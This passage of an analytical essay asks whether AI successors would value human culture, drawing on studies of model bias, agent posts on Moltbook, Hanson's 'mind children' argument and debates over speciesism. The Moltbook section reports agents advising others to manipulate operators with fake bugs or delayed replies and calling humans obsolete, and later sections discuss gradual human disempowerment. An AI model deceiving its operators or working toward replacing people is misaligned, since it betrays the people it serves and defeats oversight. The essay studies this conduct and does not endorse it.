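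If a machine with both habits sorted the contents of a human house, it might admire a letter from a drawer marked "Grandmother's letters" but throw out an equally good unmarked one and keep a machine's neater summary of it. Human works would then be safer in a well-catalogued museum than unlabelled in an attic.

However, the two cues may be merging. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models unlabelled texts and asked whether a human or a machine had written them. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment were probably reacting to style without knowing whose it was, but a current model could often tell without a label whether the author was human. If it recognised a text as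 human, the halo might help the writer even though the model liked her prose less.

### What AI agents write about humans

In all these experiments, a researcher asked the question. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) instead studied what AI agents post on Moltbook, a social network made for them. An agent is a language model that can act by itself over time, usually on behalf of the person who set it up, its operator. The researchers' copy of the site, from April 2026, contains 1.08 million posts by 103,408 agents.

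They searched the posts for sentences that generalise about humans, such as "Humans crave attention", and had the model GPT-5.1 sort the results by theme. It found 10,943 generalisations. On a sample, its labels matched those of the majority of three human readers 90% of the time on whether a sentence was a generalisation, and 76% of the time on its main theme. The percentages below are out of all 10,943.

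| What the sentence was about | Share |
|---|---|
| Competence: how able and reliable humans are | 32.9% |
| How humans understand and interpret things | 16.4% |
| Human habits and culture | 12.2% |
| Having a body, being mortal, being a person | 8.6% |
| What humans want or avoid | 6.8% |
| Autonomy: whether humans direct their own lives | 6.3% |
| Human feelings | 5.4% |
| Morality | 4.4% |
| Friendliness | 4.4% |
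| The roles humans play towards agents | 2.5% |
| Unclear | 0.2% |

Agents mostly passed judgment when they wrote about humans' competence, autonomy, morality and friendliness, and 73% of their sentences on these themes were negative. They typically complained that humans are slow, forgetful and unable to check work at a machine's speed. They also wrote that humans preach values they don't live by, demand service without giving any care in return, and think they are free while following a script. On the other themes, 85% of sentences were neutral, describing humans without praising or blaming them.

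The candidate sentences came from 14,729 posts, about 1.4% of the total, so these figures don't mean that agents spend their time disparaging humans. The search will have missed some, partly because it ignored sentences that referred to humans only as "people". Agents who wrote about habits and culture, the theme closest to heritage, mostly just described what humans do.

A small number of posts were openly hostile. Some recommended manipulating operators with fake bugs or delayed replies, while others called humans obsolete or imagined replacing them. Xu and colleagues also tracked insulting words for humans, such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that used such a word and received comments, 11 had a comment that repeated it.

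### How much the operators might explain

Operators can give their agents a personality and tell them what to write about, so a post about "meatbags" may reflect an operator's sense of humour. Xu and colleagues accept that some of the hostile posts may come from style or persona. They studied the posts but not the operators' instructions, so any particular sentence could be the result of an instruction.

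It's less likely that a few mischievous operators produced the whole pattern. The busiest agent wrote 2.9% of the generalisations and the top ten wrote 14.3%. They were about as concentrated as if 251 agents had each written the same number, which is far too many for a handful of agents to be responsible, but a tiny part of a network with more than 100,000 members. One person may run several agents, so we can't tell from these figures how many people were involved.

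Operators could also have shaped the posts without meaning to. Many agents do office work and wait for a human to approve each step, which gives them frequent reason to write that humans are slow. Other agents may have received similar instructions from people who wanted an entertaining robot. However, Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which Moltbook agents' posts often followed their general knowledge rather than their assigned personas, and that knowledge includes many stories in which robots despise people.

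An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same model with a friendly persona, a hostile persona and no persona, then comparing what it writes about humans. Without that comparison, the Moltbook posts are better evidence of how agents write in the situations their operators set up than of any settled opinion about humans.

### From picking a text to keeping a manuscript

The models gave up nothing by choosing Queneau's version, and their choice didn't affect the texts they rejected. A conscious successor that valued our work would have to mind losing it, and we don't know whether today's models can mind anything.

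The experiments also didn't test whether models care about originals or heritage. The judges compared two different texts, whereas the children who preferred the Queen's own goblet believed they were comparing it with an exact duplicate. The halo does show that a claim about a text's origin can change how a model treats it, which is part of caring about originals. But the models favoured GPT-4's work just as much when it carried Queneau's name, and they had no reason to check whether the attribution was true.

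A better test would give an agent limited computing time for its own projects and let it use some of that time to protect a manuscript. The researchers would tell it that a perfect scan existed and that nobody would ever check what it did. If it kept giving up time to protect the manuscript, that would be stronger evidence that it valued human work than any number of high scores for Queneau, though it could still be mimicry.

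The result would also hold only for that version of the model. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned to continue text favoured the group called "we" and were hostile to outsiders. Only some of the models that developers had trained further, to follow instructions or suit people's preferences, did the same. Further training may therefore weaken a bias that a model picked up from human writing, and could presumably strengthen one too.

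Developers have good reasons to remove these preferences. Laurito and colleagues want them to correct the preference for machine prose because it could harm people who do their own writing, and a teacher who uses a model to grade essays won't want the name on an essay to affect its grade. Training away both biases would produce a fairer judge, whose verdict on the story about the bus wouldn't depend on whether Queneau or GPT-4 had written it.

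## Robin Hanson's case for treating AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks people who fear future AIs have mistaken their own offspring for invaders. He borrows Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" and means it literally. If he is right, machines that inherited our museum would be in much the same position as great-grandchildren who inherited it, and we would have similar reasons to wish them well.

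Hanson makes the case in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and in many posts on his blog, including Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Put together, his argument has six steps:

1. Darwinian selection works on anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency. Those later things are its descendants, whether or not they contain DNA.
2. People pass on culture in this way, and for at least ten thousand years culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has. Most of the values we cherish came to us through culture.
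3. AIs are now inheriting our culture. We want them to fit into our world, so we give them tendencies towards friendship, art, music, law and much else, and they will tend to give the same tendencies to the AIs they help to build.
4. So AIs are our descendants.
5. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but they indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
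6. So we should indulge AIs, and let them change and outgrow us.

One reader of the blog objected that few evolutionary biologists would accept the first step, because they use "descendants" to mean biological offspring. Hanson could call AIs our heirs instead without losing much. The first four steps would still describe something real, since AIs learn from us and resemble us as a result.

The last step of the argument is harder to defend. Even if every evolved creature indulges its descendants, it doesn't follow that we ought to. Hanson writes that natural selection does not "approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones, but natural selection is a process and can't approve of anything. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked what good such approval did the therapsids, the extinct animals from which mammals evolved. Why should a therapsid clever enough to foresee mice have cared whether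 mice would exist in 200 million years, or whether they would descend from lizards instead?

Step 5 is also only roughly true. Parental instincts respond to the usual signs of offspring rather than to descent itself, so a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest. People might likewise feel tender towards a robot with large eyes and feel nothing for a data centre that had absorbed all of Shakespeare. Hanson would say that they had failed to recognise their descendants. But he would then need a reason other than the instinct for us to indulge things that don't trigger it.

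Hanson also compares fear of AI to a proposal to ban people from leaving the Earth, on the grounds that space is so big that space people would eventually dominate and might kill everyone here. He thinks the ban would be a mistake, since no space people exist yet and any who came to exist would be our descendants. But the ban sounds silly partly because we assume the settlers would have human minds. If we had good reason to expect them to come back and kill everyone, their ancestry wouldn't make the launch a good idea.

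### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Descent in Hanson's sense is so common that most of it can't matter much. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, but they have very little in common with you and friction soon stops them. An avalanche is a longer cascade, and a nuclear bomb sets off one longer still, but both stop. A self-copying computer virus will probably die out fairly soon too, unless its author lets the copies change.

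A novel resembles its author in some ways, and it may lead other writers to produce similar novels. Hanson counts both those writers and their books as the first author's descendants. But novels depend much more on people to reproduce than people do on novels.

According to Hanson, the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread widely whatever happens. He thinks advanced AIs will do very well by these standards, because AIs already absorb nearly all the culture they can, and their capacity to absorb it is growing.

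Hanson makes a reasonable case that AIs will inherit a lot and spread widely, but his other two standards are more of a problem. Today's AIs need our support, but a superintelligence wouldn't. Hanson and his critics also disagree about whether AIs would harm our other descendants. If the machines in the museum played the violin well but had killed the people who built it, they would be terrible descendants by Hanson's own test.

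Hanson says pebbles make poor descendants because they do little to promote your influence on the universe. Many parents don't care about such influence. They want their children to be happy, and they don't think less of a daughter who has no children and writes no novels.

### Three objections and a poll

Hanson recorded 13 conversations with people worried about AI, and usually asked why they wanted to treat AI descendants differently from biological ("bio-squishy") ones. He reports on Overcoming Bias that most accepted future AIs of human ability as descendants. Most were also content for biological descendants to become more powerful than earlier generations, win conflicts with them and change their values. But most did not want AIs to do the same, and they gave three main reasons.

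Some doubted that AIs would be conscious, because they are made of different materials from us. In *AI is Acceleration* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that we know very little about which physical systems are conscious. He argues that changing our food or adding tools to our brains has therefore always carried some risk of ending our experiences, and that the risk grows as we alter ourselves more.

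This shows that the doubt isn't unique to machines, but its size matters. A great-granddaughter with a brain implant would have begun life as we did, and most of her brain would work as ours does, so we would have good reason to think her conscious. We don't have those reasons to think a machine is conscious. *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026) describes how far apart the two sides remain. Pope Leo XIV has written that AIs feel neither joy nor pain, while some researchers see signs that language models can access and use some of their own thoughts, which is not the same as feeling anything. People deciding whether to build machine successors can't assume, as we have, that the machines would be conscious.

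Others expected AIs' values to change far more than human values, because DNA changes slowly and holds some of our values in place. Hanson thinks they misunderstand human nature, since culture gave us most of the values we cherish. He adds that they should object less to AIs whose core values are hard to change.

Hanson is probably right that DNA doesn't directly supply values such as democracy and religious tolerance, which most of our ancestors did without. But people in every culture love their children and grieve for their dead, and a way of life that ignored this would be hard to keep up. Even if DNA supplies few of our values directly, it could still limit which cultures can last.

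The third group objected to the speed of change. They approved of today's pace, which is already much faster than in the past, and even hoped to live long enough to see later generations with very different values. But AIs might have much shorter generations than we do, which would make society change faster still. Hanson ran a poll on X about a technology that would produce human adults in two years instead of 20, and so make social change ten times faster. Only about 14% of voters said they would mind. He concludes that people who complain about the speed of change actually object to AIs because they think biological humans are special.

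A rough calculation shows why somebody might honestly mind the speed. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the values of the one before. A century contains five generations of 20 years or 50 generations of two years, so the share of today's values left at the end is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77% with 20-year generations

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% with two-year generations

Hanson could reply that the slower generations would also be down to 8% after a thousand years. But someone who lived through the fast century would end up having little in common with her own family, and society would have less time to notice a bad change before the next one arrived. Both are reasons to care about the speed of change, even if everyone involved is human.

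The poll can't show how many people have such reasons. Hanson's followers who chose to vote are not a random sample of the public. A commenter on *What are reasonable AI fears* wondered how the voters in another of his polls compared with other populations. The question also combined a shorter childhood with a faster society, and some voters may have thought mainly about the childhood. One reader suspected that many parents would prefer a device that made their children grow up more slowly.

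Hanson argues that people accept from humans what they reject from machines. To show this, he would need to know what the same voters, or similar ones, think about AI. The 14% might be the same people who worry about fast AIs, in which case they are consistent. He could ask a random half of the voters about fast-growing humans and the other half about AIs, describing the social change in the same words. A large gap between the two halves' answers would show that people apply a double standard, though they might have good reasons for it.

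### Learning a culture and caring about it

Whether machines would preserve human culture depends mostly on the values they inherit from us. In *This Time Is Always Different*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that AIs are absorbing our cultural values from our texts, including some respect for ancestors. A machine that respected its human ancestors would have a reason to preserve things they made, such as violins.

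Matthew Barnett, who is also relatively hopeful about AI, makes a similar argument. He thinks that on several views that treat consciousness as physical, we should expect AIs to be conscious even if they don't want what we want. He also thinks developers will probably train them on human data, so they will largely share our social and moral concepts. He therefore sees little reason to think AIs less deserving of life and liberty than humans, and would be as happy to give them some control over the future as he would human children whose values differed from his.

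Barnett also spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4, and thought it reasoned well about strange moral cases that it was unlikely to have seen before. He accepts that GPT-4 might understand human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that the training worked.

But a machine could share our concepts without sharing our values, just as a scholar can know a religion without believing it. This does little to weaken Barnett's conclusion about how we should treat AIs, because the scholar deserves life and liberty as much as the believers do. It is a bigger problem for Hanson, whose argument depends on AIs passing on our values and not just an accurate description of them.

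The comparison may be unfair to machines, though. The scholar already had commitments when she first read about the religion, and those keep her at a distance from it. A new machine has no earlier commitments to make it resist what it reads, so it might believe it. Whatever it comes to care about has to come from its design, its training or what happens to it later.

A child learns mostly from a few people whose approval she wants, but an AI reads the scriptures of every faith along with the pamphlets denouncing them, and it can't believe them all. It may end up as detached as a scholar, and care mainly about whatever its developers rewarded. A reader on Overcoming Bias thinks many of Hanson's opponents are more sceptical still, and expect AIs to have no values, only a thoughtless drive to optimise something.

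### Loving and raising children

Even if machines inherited our values, we might not care about them as we care about our grandchildren. One reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that people rarely give moral weight to descendants as such. They are attached to particular people, and to humanity in general because humans share traits such as the capacity for human-like experience.

The point about particular people fits how parents behave. A couple who adopt a newborn love her although she has none of their DNA and hasn't yet learned anything from them, so neither kind of inheritance Hanson describes explains their love. But attachment to particular people doesn't reach very far into the future, since nobody alive today knows anyone who will be born in 2300. Perhaps we care about those people because we love our children, who will love theirs. If our grandchildren came to love machines, we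 could care about those machines for the same reason.

Hanson separates loyalty to people from loyalty to a culture. In the opening passage of *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says he will stay loyal to his loved ones but can't stay loyal to his culture. If the two loyalties are separate, he can't establish that we owe AIs a parent's loyalty just by showing that they carry our culture.

Hanson also compares guiding AIs to bringing up children. In *Beware Othering AIs*, published on Overcoming Bias in September 2026, he wrote that AIs may need discipline while they are young and immature, but our teaching should eventually show them how to join civilisation, and then they can be free.

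Parents, however, have far less control than AI developers. A mother who wants her son to love Bach can only play it to him and hope he likes it, while engineers can look inside a machine, adjust it and test it again. One reader observed on Overcoming Bias that it is sadly easy to convince a person that he is Jesus, but very hard to convince him that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude talk as if it were the bridge by turning up a single feature inside the model.

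This control might one day let engineers give a machine a love of Bach's music that no upbringing could guarantee in a child. But a later engineer could quickly remove that love, and perhaps the machine could too. What children come to love is better protected, because children are hard to redesign.

### When machines run the culture

Culture has so far needed people to make it, enjoy it and teach it to others. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence has helped to keep culture roughly in line with human needs, since a culture that ruined its people tended to die out with them. If AIs took over most of the writing, composing, recommending and even conversation, songs and ideas could spread without doing people any good. Nobody would have to intend this, and each step might look like a convenience.

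Culture can already spread at people's expense. On Memetics (2024) calls items of culture that pass between people "memes". When people lived in small groups, they got many of their memes from their families, and memes that parents passed on to their children spread better when the people who held them had children. People now get most of their memes from outside the family, and On Memetics compares some of these to parasites that sterilise their hosts and use their resources to spread.

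This raises a difficulty for Hanson's second step. He calls culture part of our "genes", meaning whatever in us shapes our own and our descendants' behaviour. But if culture is more like something that lives in us, sometimes at our expense, then machines that inherit it are descendants of the culture more than of us. Passing it on to them would influence the future, but that alone wouldn't give us reason to think of them as family, just as a man who passes on a cold doesn't think of the people he infects as family.

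One of Hanson's readers argued that if AIs competed hard enough, they would keep only the features that helped them gain resources and copy themselves. Seeming to like people might help with that, but actually liking them could be a disadvantage, so the AIs that stopped liking us would outgrow the rest. People and institutions might prevent this by rewarding sincere cooperation and punishing fraud, but only if they could tell the two apart and kept the power to punish.

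Hanson expects competition to do some good. He worries about "cultural drift", meaning that modern cultures are changing quickly without enough pressure to weed out changes that make them less able to survive. He cites low birth rates as evidence. He writes on Overcoming Bias that he has become a bit more optimistic about solving this problem if broadly human-level AI arrives before our civilisation falls. A reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures that were better at surviving, when the obvious way for them to improve would be to cut people out altogether.

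People could survive this and still lose their say over the culture around them. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he saw no alternative to humanity's permanent disempowerment under an AI he hoped would be benevolent. He said this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but it was much better than everybody dying.

### Human descendants discard culture too

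Hanson's strongest reply is that our human descendants won't keep our culture either. The Athenians built the Parthenon for Athena, and later Greeks stopped worshipping her and turned it into a church. Hanson notes that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and could eventually win most conflicts with those ancestors. Ancestors usually made great sacrifices for their descendants anyway. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes Hanson as trying to reframe fears about AI as part of a wider fear of the future and of changing values.

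The reply works well against anyone who rejects machine heirs only because they would change things. Such a person should be just as upset about great-grandchildren who find Bach boring, and some people are. One of Hanson's readers likes to ask how people would feel if all their children changed their religion and were happy and prosperous. He says he would be completely fine with it, but a relative of his would be horrified.

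Most people fall somewhere between the two, and can reasonably care about how much changes. A reader on Overcoming Bias imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer. The hunter-gatherer would find most of it incomprehensible and think that much of value had been lost, but he would recognise families, love and beauty, and could still care about such a future. He couldn't care about a world of spotless, empty houses run by machines that wanted only to clean. The reader thinks human minds will keep producing futures of the first kind, while machines could produce either. The reply on the blog was that the range of human values is terrifying enough already. That is true, but machines could add new ways for things to go wrong.

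Someone can therefore accept large changes in human beings and object to machines without contradiction. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, welcomes enhancing humans gradually and democratically but opposes creating "completely alien machine minds". His objection is weaker against machines that had learned most of what they knew from us, since it is unclear how alien those would be.

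Hanson is right that we can't count on human heirs to look after our culture, but that was never the main reason for wanting human heirs. Great-grandchildren who threw out every violin would still be people whose lives could go well. If machines replaced us and threw out the violins, there would be no people left either, and the only consolation would be whatever the machines' own lives were worth.

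It also isn't obvious that change is acceptable just because it has always happened. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values, but almost any successor would be glad of whatever produced it, including a machine that wanted only paperclips. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, among others, notes how much Hanson dislikes some of the changes under way. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view these changes are a problem, since in a healthy evolutionary system some cultures die out and better-adapted ones replace them.

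Successors who discard a culture are arguably a problem for anyone who loves it, and Hanson seems to be such a person. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that his main request is to save cherished parts of our culture from successor civilisations that would discard them. When a reader noted the tension with his enthusiasm for new technology, he answered that he wants to allow a lot of change while still preserving some things he cherishes. Many people who worry about machine successors want much the same. Hanson's warning that their grandchildren may also discard this culture adds to their worries but does not resolve their concern about machines.

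## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

Robin Hanson suspects that many people who object to machine heirs simply think biological humans are special. Larry Page accused Elon Musk of the same thing in July 2015, at Musk's forty-fourth birthday party. Page was running Google at the time, and the two were old friends.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article whose reporters spoke to two of the guests, describes the argument. Page and Musk sat by a fire pit in the Napa Valley after dinner and argued about AI while other guests gathered to listen. Page said that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Eventually Page called him a "specieist".

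The physicist Max Tegmark was also at the party. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he recounts that Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that it wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page had told Tegmark over dinner that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring.

None of these accounts comes from Page, and Musk's is the harshest. In April 2026 Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Tegmark's description of the party includes no such answer, though Musk may have been recalling another conversation. Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, and he told the jury that the company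 exists because of Page's insult, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The date of the quarrel is also uncertain, since Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. We don't know exactly what Page thinks, but we can still ask whether the charge is a good one.

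The two main accounts define "specieist" differently. For Metz and colleagues, a specieist favours humans over the digital life forms of the future. For Tegmark, a specieist treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon. Someone could favour humans without thinking digital life inferior, just as a father who buys his daughter a violin can favour her over the girl next door without thinking that girl inferior.

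### Singer's argument

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so two pains that are equally intense and last equally long matter equally, whoever feels them. Racists violate this principle by giving more weight to the interests of their own race, and speciesists do the same with their own species.

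The principle doesn't imply that pigs should vote, because pigs have no interest in voting. It doesn't even imply that killing a pig is as bad as killing an adult human, who may have plans that death would cut short.

If humans matter more because they can reason and talk, then newborn babies and some adults with severe brain damage, who can't, have no stronger claim on us than a pig with similar abilities. If they do have a stronger claim, it seems to rest on their species alone, and Singer thinks this is no better than resting it on skin colour.

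This argument doesn't depend on biology, so it applies easily to machines. Singer told Big Think that he saw no reason to deny rights like ours to a machine that felt joy and misery and was aware of itself. He and Agata Sagan warn in Project Syndicate's *Rights for Robots?* that people could mistreat conscious robots on a large scale if they failed to recognise the robots' moral standing.

But Singer's argument supports Page less than it might seem to. It protects only beings with interests, so it matters whether machines are conscious. Singer also wouldn't be content to let the best intelligence win a competition for resources, since the losers' interests would count as much as the winners'.

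### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The best-known defence of favouring humans is "The Human Prejudice", a late lecture by the philosopher Bernard Williams, published after his death in 2003. Christopher Grau explains and defends it in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016).

Williams agrees with Singer that humans have no special importance to the universe. He thinks nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view. Human beings matter more to us, and Williams thinks that is enough. If a critic says we should care about sentience or rationality instead of species, Williams asks why. Perhaps the critic picks those properties because we value them, but we value being human too. Or perhaps the critic thinks those properties are "simply better", and so seems to imagine them "being cheered on by the universe", in Williams's phrase.

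This would put Musk's preference on the same footing as Singer's. Grau accepts that Williams could say little against someone who valued sentience but not humanity as such, except that this person's values had no firmer foundation than anyone else's.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu denies that concern for humanity is on the same footing as concern about pain. He thinks we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we care about it. Grau answers that if such reasons exist, humans could also have one to care about humanity. That is possible, but the case for pain looks stronger. Anyone who has burned a hand has some evidence that pain is bad, and it is hard to think of equally direct evidence that belonging to a species matters.

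Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everybody's suffering equally. He thinks such an observer would find this unbearable and want to destroy the planet, and that we stay sane only because we cannot care equally about all suffering. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would share everybody's happiness as well. Grau replies that the happiness might be little consolation to anyone who felt all that pain. But impartial concern need not require such feelings. A judge can apply the same law to a neighbour and a stranger while feeling differently about them.

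To show that we already accept loyalty to our species, Williams imagines that aliens come to Earth. They are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, they understand us well, and they conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. In a milder version, they would painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as they needed to. Singer's principle seems to require us to help them if their calculations are right. Williams thinks the only question left to ask is "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compares people who resist the aliens to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against assimilation, although he knows well that such loyalties have produced lies and violence.

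Singer replied that we have heard the question before, in wars and racial conflicts, where people ask it to make anyone who doubts the cause look like a traitor. He has also accepted the conclusion that Williams hoped would embarrass him, saying in an interview that he was on the aliens' side if they really would produce more happiness for everyone affected, not just for themselves.

Savulescu concentrates on aliens who want to destroy us, and Grau complains that this neglects the milder version, which Williams thought was the difficult one. The milder version is also closer to the question about machines, because kind successors might keep every human alive but replace human culture with something that made us all happier. We could object to that without loyalty to our species, because it is wrong to alter people's minds without their consent. Islanders would have the same complaint if human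 missionaries did this to them.

### What "human" means

Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary thing to care about, since it is only a matter of genes or who can breed with whom. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species isn't what matters to us.

Grau thinks this shows only that biologists' definition of our species doesn't matter to us. The everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and we would go on thinking of our silicon neighbours as human. He notes that we also treat human beings specially in ways that have nothing to do with their mental abilities, such as not eating our dead.

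Grau may be right, but his answer makes Williams's appeal to loyalty less useful to Musk. If a silicon neighbour who went to school with us is one of us, then a machine brought up on our books, jokes and music might be one of us too, depending on how strange its life had become.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends something similar in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He thinks humanness is morally valuable in itself, apart from happiness. At Pompeii we are moved by people who died holding hands, and by the notices warning visitors about the dog, because we recognise their lives. Hoel suggests judging a future civilisation by whether it could still appreciate Shakespeare. He expects machines to fail because he doubts they would be conscious, but if they were, as we are assuming, some might pass. Hoel also fears that genetically designed people would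 despise Shakespeare as a kind of Neanderthal. His test, which protects a way of life that only humans have lived so far, could therefore favour some machines over some of our biological descendants.

### Persons rather than humans

In "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016), Shelly Kagan doubts that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. Kagan argues that Singer relies on the intuition that suffering matters, and that a speciesist can likewise rely on the intuition that humans matter.

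But Kagan also doubts that many people are speciesists. Superman was born on Krypton, and hardly anyone thinks that this would make it less bad to kill him. Kagan suggests that most of us give special weight to persons, meaning beings that are rational, self-aware and conscious of having a past and a future. He calls this view personism. Severe brain damage prevents some humans from ever becoming persons. He suggests that they may deserve some extra weight too, because they could have been persons.

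If the machines who inherited our museum made plans, kept promises and argued about Bach, a personist would count them as persons and give them the same standing as us. The idea of beings who could have been persons is harder to apply. A child with brain damage could have been a person if an accident hadn't happened. In some sense, an office computer could have been one if somebody had installed different software, yet nobody thinks we owe it anything for that reason. Kagan would have to explain why a change of software doesn't count, perhaps because it would replace the machine's mind rather than develop it.

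Personism might also justify favouring machines over us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, suggest that if our sophisticated minds justify sacrificing ten million ants to save one human, a machine's much more sophisticated mind might justify sacrificing humans to save it. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans have just enough ability to outrank every animal, but that no being with greater ability could outrank us.

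A personist can reply that personhood works like the right to vote. An adult has to meet certain conditions to vote, but a brilliant adult doesn't get two votes. Most of us believe something like this about humans, whose abilities vary a great deal. We would have more reason to trust this belief if we had held it when we expected to be the clever ones. There is some evidence that we did, since few people think a genius may kill someone of average intelligence to save himself.

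### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander tests the charge of speciesism with a less friendly set of aliens. He first grants Page almost everything, supposing that future AIs are certainly conscious, exist as separate individuals and care about art and philosophy. He would still resist being replaced, and tries to work out why.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn from intercepted messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams of their own, but we could defeat them with a trick such as a computer virus. Alexander bets that even Page would want us to use it. He asks whether that would be speciesist, and whether a Native American was racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He concludes that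 the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than who is superior.

This seems right, but it means the fleet example can't show that humans matter more than aliens. Imagine ten men break into a woman's house to murder her, and she can survive only by killing all ten. Most people think she may do so, and they don't think she matters ten times as much as each of the men. She may kill them because they are trying to murder her. We could sink the alien fleet for the same reason, while believing that each alien matters as much as each of us.

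A better test is to reverse the attack. Suppose a human fleet tries to exterminate peaceful aliens and take their planet, and the aliens can save themselves only by destroying the fleet. Anyone who believes in equal rights should think the aliens may destroy it. A person who thinks humans should win whichever side attacks really does treat aliens as inferior.

By this test, much of what Musk reportedly said by the fire pit was not speciesist. He was afraid that machines would destroy humanity, and you don't have to rank humans above machines to object to that. But he reportedly also told Page, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", which sounds like a preference he would hold even if nobody were in danger.

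### Peaceful replacement

To find out whether such a preference is justified, we have to consider a case without the attack. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept AIs as replacements if they didn't want to replace us by force. Suppose that people freely choose to have fewer children for several centuries. The last humans live long, comfortable lives and don't mind being the last. Conscious machines move into the empty cities. There are as many of them as there would have been humans, their lives are just as good, and they keep the museum open.

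In another possible future, birth rates recover and humans live in those cities instead. Both futures contain the same number of equally good lives, and nobody violates anyone's rights in either. Someone with purely impartial concern would have no reason to prefer the future with humans.

Many people would prefer it anyway, but their reason may not be partiality towards humans. Saying that the machines are conscious is much easier than imagining it, so some people may still be picturing empty cities full of moving metal. Others may doubt that the machines would stay peaceful, or feel sorry for the last humans despite being told that they were content. These would be good worries in real life, but the preference is partiality towards humans only if people would still hold it after setting all of them aside.

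Such a preference needn't involve contempt for machines. The last speakers of a language may grieve that nobody will speak it after them, without thinking that a neighbouring language is inferior or that its speakers deserve less. It is a separate question whether their grief gives them a reason to act, for instance by spending public money on lessons that nobody wants.

### Family, species and race

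The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends preferring humans by comparing it with preferring one's own family. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, examine a similar idea as an argument against radically altering human beings. On this view, we may be partial to human nature because it is ours, as we may be partial to ourselves, our friends or our country, although it has no special value in itself. They note that Williams suggested something like this, as did G. A. Cohen, who defended keeping valuable things because they already exist, but neither fully developed it.

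The comparison is attractive because it separates the two definitions of a speciesist. If a father can pull only one child from a river and saves his daughter, he doesn't imply that the other child is worth less. He would expect the other child's father to save his own child. People who prefer a human future could likewise accept that machines have equal standing and might prefer a machine future.

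The philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species is the right sort of relationship to justify favouring humans. A father has looked after his daughter, she depends on him, and they know each other closely. We have none of this with a stranger on the other side of the world, or with our distant descendants. Simply as members of the same species, we share only biological features with them, and members of a race share biological features too.

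McMahan also points out that a special relationship gives us extra duties to some people without reducing what we owe to everyone else. The father may rescue his daughter first, but if she needs a kidney, he may not take one from the other child. So even if we may favour humans, it doesn't follow that we may harm machines for our benefit.

The most serious objection is that a racist could make the same comparison with family. He could say that he doesn't consider other races inferior and only prefers his own, as everybody prefers their family. Anyone who uses the comparison to defend preferring humans needs to explain why it doesn't also excuse the racist.

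An online essay, *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, replies that racism is bad because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. This reply assumes that human dignity is the kind that counts. A conscious machine could fairly ask why diminishing its dignity is any better.

Williams says that racists tend to invent further reasons when challenged, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans usually feel no need to say more than "it's a human being". Savulescu answers that a racist who stopped inventing reasons and simply said "it's my race" would still be a racist. Grau defends Williams by saying that he was describing how people think, and never claimed that the difference alone proved his case. But if Williams was only describing how people think, the difference can't answer the objection.

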